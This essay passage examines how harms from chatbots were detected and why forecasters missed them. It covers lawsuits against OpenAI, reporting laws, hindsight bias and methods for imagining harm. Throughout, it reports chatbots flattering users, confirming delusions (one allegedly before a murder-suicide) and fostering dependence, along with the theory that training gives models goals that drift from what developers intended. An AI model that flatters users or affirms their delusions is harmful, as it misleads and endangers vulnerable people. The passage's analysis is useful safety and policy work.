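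Incident databases are better suited to detecting unexpected harms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection begun in 2020, groups news reports and other accounts by event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news automatically. An analyst who saw several similar stories in a month could raise an alarm without knowing what caused the harm. But an incident has to reach the press first, so these databases would have contained little about delusions before journalists began publishing the cases in spring 2025. They also can't provide a rate of harm, because they don't count the people who used the product safely.

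Doctors, unlike journalists and software engineers, can examine the patient. But many do not ask about chatbots, and a case report takes months to write and publish. A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can send a short form to the regulator the same day, without proof. There is no established equivalent for chatbots that obliges the developer to respond. A routine question at admission about recent chatbot use would take little time and make later searches of hospital records far more informative.

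### What the courts may reveal

Outsiders may only be able to learn what a company's staff knew before a release through discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. Fortune (2025) reports that the seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Chat logs alone can't confirm or refute that claim, but internal emails and test results could.

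Most of the private suits against OpenAI in California's state courts now proceed together. Lawyers requested this in November 2025, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight cases in their request. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The Raines opposed the request, as did the bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams. Adams's son killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In early 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) agreed to coordinate the cases, by then twelve, and paused them until a trial judge was in place.

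By 1 December 2026, the group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families say ChatGPT is a defective product. OpenAI calls it a service, and if the court agrees, the strict rules on defective products may not apply. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists three more unsettled questions: whether the law that protects websites from liability for users' posts also protects AI companies, whether a chatbot's output counts as free speech, and whether the usual test for a faulty design works for a language model. A federal judge considered some of these questions in the Garcia case, but the parties settled before trial.

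The estate of Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, is also suing OpenAI in a related federal case. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss that suit as a duplicate of the state one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused a killing is a different question from whether it did so in a way that caused a suicide. The ruling was procedural and did not decide either question.

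On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main accusation is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent. A claim of false advertising depends largely on what a company said and what it knew, so the states may not have to prove that a chatbot caused any one person's delusion, which is the hardest part of the private cases.

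Courts detect harm slowly. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. The family sued six months after his death, long enough for OpenAI to have replaced the model he used. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so his conversations in late March and April must have been with a newer model. If the allegations are accurate, the problem continued after GPT-4o was removed.

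A settlement can also keep documents private. The families are seeking compensation and accountability, and they have no duty to publish what they learn. Evidence about a few people whose cases went very badly will rarely show researchers how often a model failed.

### What the law makes companies report

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm, especially to children. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission used a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It could learn what the companies measure before a release, which outsiders have mostly had to guess. But a similar study of social media began in December 2020 and didn't produce its report until September 2024. At that pace, this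 one would finish in the middle of 2029.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and publish it. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

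The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, Adam alone would have added more than 100, and each would have looked like a safeguard that worked. A rise could mean that more users were in distress, that the software had got better at detecting distress, or that the product had gained users. Operators do not have to report delusions or dependence.

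China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law, which does not deal directly with emotional reliance. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user openly spoke of suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or another emergency contact. But providers can assess all users' emotions only by monitoring their private conversations, and psychologists have no generally accepted test for chatbot addiction.

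Drug regulators have long experience with harms that appear only after release. A typical new drug has been tested on a few thousand people, so by the rule of three its maker can't exclude a reaction that affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. The law therefore requires companies to keep monitoring for harmful reactions after the drug is released.

| Rules | What a company must report | To whom |
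|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Number of crisis referrals and its procedures on suicide, every year from July 2027 | State suicide prevention office |
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents with the most advanced models, normally within 15 days | State emergency office |
| China's draft of December 2025 | A safety assessment once a service has 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Provincial internet regulator |
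| US rules on approved drugs | Any serious reaction not listed on the label, within 15 days | Food and Drug Administration |

California's SB 53 most resembles the drug rules in form, but it has the same gap as OpenAI's framework. It mainly covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, so a thousand separate breakdowns would not qualify. Under the drug rules, a company must report harm to even one patient, whether or not it believes the drug was responsible.

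Regulators then compare the reports. Suppose 60 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mention delusions (6%), compared with 200 of 10,000 reports about all the others (2%). Delusions would then come up three times as often in reports about the first chatbot. This would not prove that the chatbot causes delusions, since a famous news story could also prompt more such reports, but it would give regulators a reason to demand the company's data. Regulators can make this comparison without knowing how many people use each chatbot. It would not reveal a fault that all chatbots share, because the percentages would be similar.

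A reporting duty for chatbots would face problems that drug regulators mostly avoid. A company can change a chatbot and reverse the change within days, whereas a pill stays the same for years, so each report would need the date and exact model version. Doctors supply many of the reports about drugs, but most chatbot users have no doctor monitoring their use. Still, a ten-minute form that relatives could submit and the company had to respond to could have revealed the pattern of spring 2025 before a Reddit thread did.

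## What does the miss say about predicting the failures of new technology?

A reporting form can reveal a harm only after it has happened. To prevent the first cases, somebody has to predict them, and the early AI-risk writers did not. The remedy depends on why they missed them. Their general theory may have been right and lacked only the details, which would call for a more detailed theory. They may have been looking in the wrong place, which would call for a wider range of concerns. Or perhaps nobody could have worked out these harms from the technology alone, which would call for more money for detecting and correcting harm after release.

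### How obvious was it beforehand?

Everyone who weighs these explanations already knows what happened, and that makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (2003) reports experiments he first published in 1975. Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage, while others also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened, whether or not it had.

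In one group, students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across all the passages, students who had read a reported outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not. This held in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts students considered important. Those who had read of a British victory thought it more relevant that British officers had learned caution from their defeats.

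Fischhoff then told other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. This barely helped, since the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists two failed replications of the experiment and one successful one, which had 890 participants. But psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis.

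Barnes's remarks on delusion stand out today for the same reason. In 2021 they were a short passage in a long essay about persuasion, and readers had no particular reason to focus on them. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the Pearl Harbor attack, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

People can also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. When asked weeks or months later to recall their answers, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Someone who now recalls worrying about chatbots and psychosis in 2022 may therefore be sincere but mistaken. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats the bias as a form of overconfidence in which people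 who find the past unsurprising underestimate how much the future will surprise them.

### Was the general theory right?

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that the episodes support their theory that developers do not get what they train for. In their view, training gives a model a rough substitute for the intended goal, and the two can lead to different behavior in unfamiliar situations. ChatGPT can explain why nobody should tell a person close to psychosis that he is a genius, yet in long conversations it has told such people that they are. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a standing instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid flattery, but Yudkowsky and Soares still found ChatGPT obsequious in August.

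Persistent flattery fits the theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that they would not be surprised if companies mostly solved the problem with patches. A successful patch would therefore not count against the theory, so either result provides little evidence about whether it is right.

The theory could still be proved wrong, for example if developers could train a goal into a model and the goal then held in every new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that when companies suppress one strange behaviour, others will appear. Researchers could test that prediction if they agreed beforehand on what counts as a new strange behaviour. Otherwise, almost any later fault in a chatbot would seem to confirm it.

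Some people who write about AI safety draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same episodes. They think the training largely worked, and that the developers' mistake was to assume that what people respond well to is good for them. Developers trained chatbots to be friendly and enthusiastic, users rewarded that behavior, and the chatbots learned to produce it. One companion character from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acted jealous because the company had instructed it to be extremely jealous.

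If a chatbot misbehaves because its company rewarded the wrong thing, a better reward should fix the behaviour. If rewards do not reliably produce the intended behaviour, a better reward will help less, or the fault will appear elsewhere. OpenAI developed tests for sycophancy and trained GPT-5 on examples where a model would normally agree too much. By its own count, sycophantic replies to questions designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% to under 6%. This suggests that much of the problem came from what the company had rewarded.

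The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support, though, because training models to be warmer also made them less accurate. Training can evidently have side effects that its designers did not choose, even when it achieves its stated aim.

The general theory therefore deserves credit for identifying the cause, as the scoring of the early forecasts found. But in 2021 it would have given a developer reason to expect only some gap between the reward and the intention. Barnes's version was more useful because she named the reward (customer feedback) and the likely fault (flattery), so a developer could have written a test for it.

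### Was everyone looking at catastrophe?

Critics have long complained that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied that the harms of AI were "real and present". They listed the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

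The events of 2025 partly support the complaint, because many early writers were thinking of a machine or a person with harmful plans. Yudkowsky and Soares still have different priorities from a psychiatrist's. They call the harm to vulnerable users tragic but write that it is not why they discuss the case.

A preoccupation with catastrophe doesn't fully explain the miss, because other subjects also drew attention away from private conversations. Some people who studied everyday harms, including Turkle and Østergaard, did much better. But the list by Bender, Gebru and colleagues contains nothing about a chatbot's effect on its user's mind, and the AI safety papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard counted mostly dealt with other everyday harms, such as misinformation and hate speech.

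People who put catastrophe first can also defend their priorities, since a small chance of an enormous loss may matter more than a certain but smaller one. For illustration, if AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people within a century, the expected loss would be eight million lives, or 80,000 a year. Scott Alexander's strict estimate, applied to a billion users, implies about 10,000 new cases of psychosis a year, many of them treatable.

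This argument depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. It also compares the size of two problems, when the practical question is how much good another hour of work would do on each. Preventing extinction might be far more important and still be very hard to make progress on. A test for flattery needed only a few dozen questions and would hardly have delayed anyone's work on catastrophe. Giving catastrophe priority can justify doing less work on smaller harms, but not skipping a test that short.

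### Could anyone have worked it out from the technology?

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton asked more generally why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody expected. He noted that people lack relevant knowledge, partly because gathering it takes time and money. They also assume that what worked before will work again. And they can want an immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest".

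All of this fits OpenAI's April update. The company had little evidence about how its chatbot affected people over months, relied on checks that had worked for earlier updates, and gave great weight to a short trial in which users liked the new version. None of these mistakes is unique to AI, so a better theory of machine learning would not have prevented them.

*ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harm from AI, starts from the idea that such harms are not purely technical, because several factors combine to produce them. The evidence on chatbots supports this. GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than on ChatGPT's website, and only some companion apps pressed users to stay. Someone who examined only the language model could not have predicted these differences, which depended on the product built around it, or known who would use that product late at night while severely short of sleep.

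David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty this creates in a 1980 book. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that people can control a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

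In 2021, a company could have decided against training chatbots on users' ratings with little objection, but it could not have cited a single patient harmed by the practice. By August 2025 such cases were well known, yet when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested so strongly that the company restored it within days. Besides the manufacturers and investors who usually come to mind, the groups with an interest in the technology included attached users, some of whom may have been at risk from the product they were defending.

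However, chatbots are easier to correct than many technologies, such as a city's road network. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version in April 2025. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also proposed ways of living with the dilemma, such as keeping several options open and preferring reversible decisions. For a chatbot, this could mean keeping the previous version available, warning customers that its personality may change, and not selling a companion as permanent.

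Genus and Stirling add that people may avoid big mistakes by using what they know about similar decisions, even when they know little about the new technology. Companies had already tuned social media to users' reactions, and Russell had described the danger of doing so in 2019.

The miss therefore doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Forecasters often extend one trend in detail and leave the rest of the world unchanged. One forecaster realised that he had overestimated how much lockdowns would matter in the Covid pandemic, because he had overlooked that people who hear about crowded hospitals will stay at home without an order. His expectations were each reasonable but did not fit together.

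The same check would have helped with chatbots. Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that hundreds of millions of people would soon talk to them, and Jongsma and colleagues had published the base rate of psychosis two years earlier. Together, these implied that tens of thousands of users would have a first episode each year even if chatbots caused none of them. A forecast that hundreds of millions of people would confide in chatbots should therefore have included some who were becoming psychotic.

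That would have led a careful reader to ask what a program trained to please people would write to those users, though it would not have shown that chatbots cause psychosis. Barnes had mostly answered that question the same year. The necessary information was available, but a forecaster had to combine a theory of training, a sales forecast and a psychiatric statistic.

### Counting the false alarms

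Warnings that came true are easy to remember, but people also need to know how many didn't come true to decide how far to trust the next one. Two well-known alarms about language models and synthetic media turned out to be exaggerated, at least as originally raised.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model far weaker than those behind ChatGPT. The company held back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released the model in stages, ending with the full version that November, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

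Before the 2024 elections, many officials and researchers feared that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale. Some voters did encounter them. In January, for example, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But Meta reported in December that AI content on politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but there is no good evidence that deepfakes decided a major election that year.

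The table puts these alarms beside some of the forecasts scored earlier. A hit here means only that the predicted kind of event occurred.

| Warning | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: GPT-2 could produce fake news and spam on a large scale | No strong evidence of misuse by November | False alarm for that model |
| Barnes, 2021: customer feedback will teach AI to flatter | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Hit |
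| Kokotajlo, 2021: many people will treat chatbots as friends by 2026 | Millions do | Hit |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI propaganda will grow | Scott Alexander judged in 2025 that it had not | False alarm at that date |
| Østergaard, 2023: chatbots may fuel delusions | Reported cases from 2025, with the cause disputed | Hit |
| Officials and researchers, 2023–24: deepfakes will disrupt the 2024 elections | Scattered incidents | False alarm |
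| GPT-4o system card, 2024: users may come to rely on the model emotionally | Grief and protests at its withdrawal | Hit |

The table overrepresents hits, because most of its forecasts are there for their bearing on the harms of 2025. Its four hits and three false alarms therefore don't show that warnings about AI are right 57% of the time. Nobody has a complete collection of the warnings that people published and then forgot.

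Some false alarms may also have been useful. Merton noted that a public prediction can lead people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. OpenAI's staged release gave others time to prepare for GPT-2, and election officials and technology companies prepared for deepfakes. These precautions may have reduced the harm, or there may have been little harm to begin with. A warning can also be right about the kind of harm but several years early, and the warnings about propaganda may turn out to be an example.

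A forecaster could avoid missing any harm by predicting all of them, but a long list doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Suppose a company receives a list of 200 possible harms, which includes all ten that will occur, and has time to test for ten. If it chooses at random, it will test for an average of 0.5 of the harms that will occur, and there is about a 59% chance that it will test for none of them.

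Specific warnings are more useful, partly because they are cheaper to check. A check is worth making if its cost is less than the loss that early discovery would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the warning is right. For example, a $1,000 test that could prevent a $1 million loss is worthwhile even if the warning has only a 1 in 500 chance of being right, because the expected saving is $2,000. Holding back a product for nine months costs far more, so it requires better evidence.

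By this rule, Østergaard's 2023 editorial deserved a response from developers even though he had no cases to report. He had written statements from five imaginary patients, which a tester could have typed into ChatGPT. If the chatbot had congratulated the patient who claimed to have a hypothesis that would save the planet, the company would have had a fault to investigate. If it had replied sensibly, the tester would have lost only an afternoon, though a sensible first reply would not have ruled out trouble later in the conversation.

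### Do methods for imagining harm work?

Several research groups have tried to make this kind of foresight less dependent on one perceptive person. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked ordinary people to write short stories about life with personal chatbots five years ahead. They argue that developers and other experts may overlook effects on people unlike themselves. They analysed 106 stories by people in the United States, after removing those that were off topic or seemed to be written by a language model.

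Forty stories described harm to individuals, and 47 described benefits to them. The harms included over-dependence, less human contact, and users who got lost in conversation with a chatbot and ended up isolated. The 106 participants took about 45 minutes on average and received $9.75 each, so their basic pay came to little more than $1,000. For that sum, the researchers obtained a fair description of emotional reliance, but companion apps already had millions of users, so it was not purely a prediction.

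The paper reports no theme of delusion or psychosis, and in some stories troubled people benefited especially from a chatbot's company. The instructions may have contributed to the omission, because people can't easily work out the consequences of a fault they have never heard of. The instructions mentioned that chatbots could be inaccurate or biased, misunderstand context and endanger privacy, but not that they tend to agree with their users.

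The choice of writers also affects which harms are predicted. White participants described undesirable effects in 59% of their stories, compared with 44% for other participants, though the sample was too small to support firm conclusions about the difference. The researchers recruited people from an online panel, and more than half had at least a bachelor's degree. They did not seek out people who had experienced psychosis or relatives who had cared for them, who would have been more likely to think of a chatbot that confirms a delusion. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that later work could ask patients how chatbots might affect their own mental health.

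*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) applies a similar method to policy and describes earlier scenario studies with varied groups as fruitful. Success in those studies meant finding and comparing ways to govern AI. It is not evidence that the participants predicted harms correctly, because a workshop can produce good policy ideas from a story that never comes true.

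Software can also help people imagine harms. *RiskLens* (2026) describes AHA!, a tool that uses a language model to generate examples of how a planned system might hurt different people. Another tool, Farsight, finds past incidents that resemble a developer's design and generates possible uses, affected people and harms for the developer to explore and edit. Its incident search could now find cases of delusion for the developer of a new companion app, but it would have found hardly any in 2023. Generated examples do not depend on past incidents, but they can easily become too numerous to use.

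*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that people and machines systematically write stories about harms that have not yet happened. It calls existing efforts of this kind "inchoate" and notes that many have no institutional form. So far, foresight has depended on individuals who happened to take an interest. A systematic effort would address that weakness, but it would not by itself make the stories more accurate.

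To find out whether these methods work, researchers would have to score the results against later events. Kieslich and colleagues could not do this when they published, because their participants set the stories about five years ahead, around 2028. Researchers could choose the scoring rules now and compare the stories with forecasts that psychiatrists and developers made in the same period. They would need to count each group's predicted harms that did not occur as well as the harms it missed, because otherwise the group that listed the most harms would score best.
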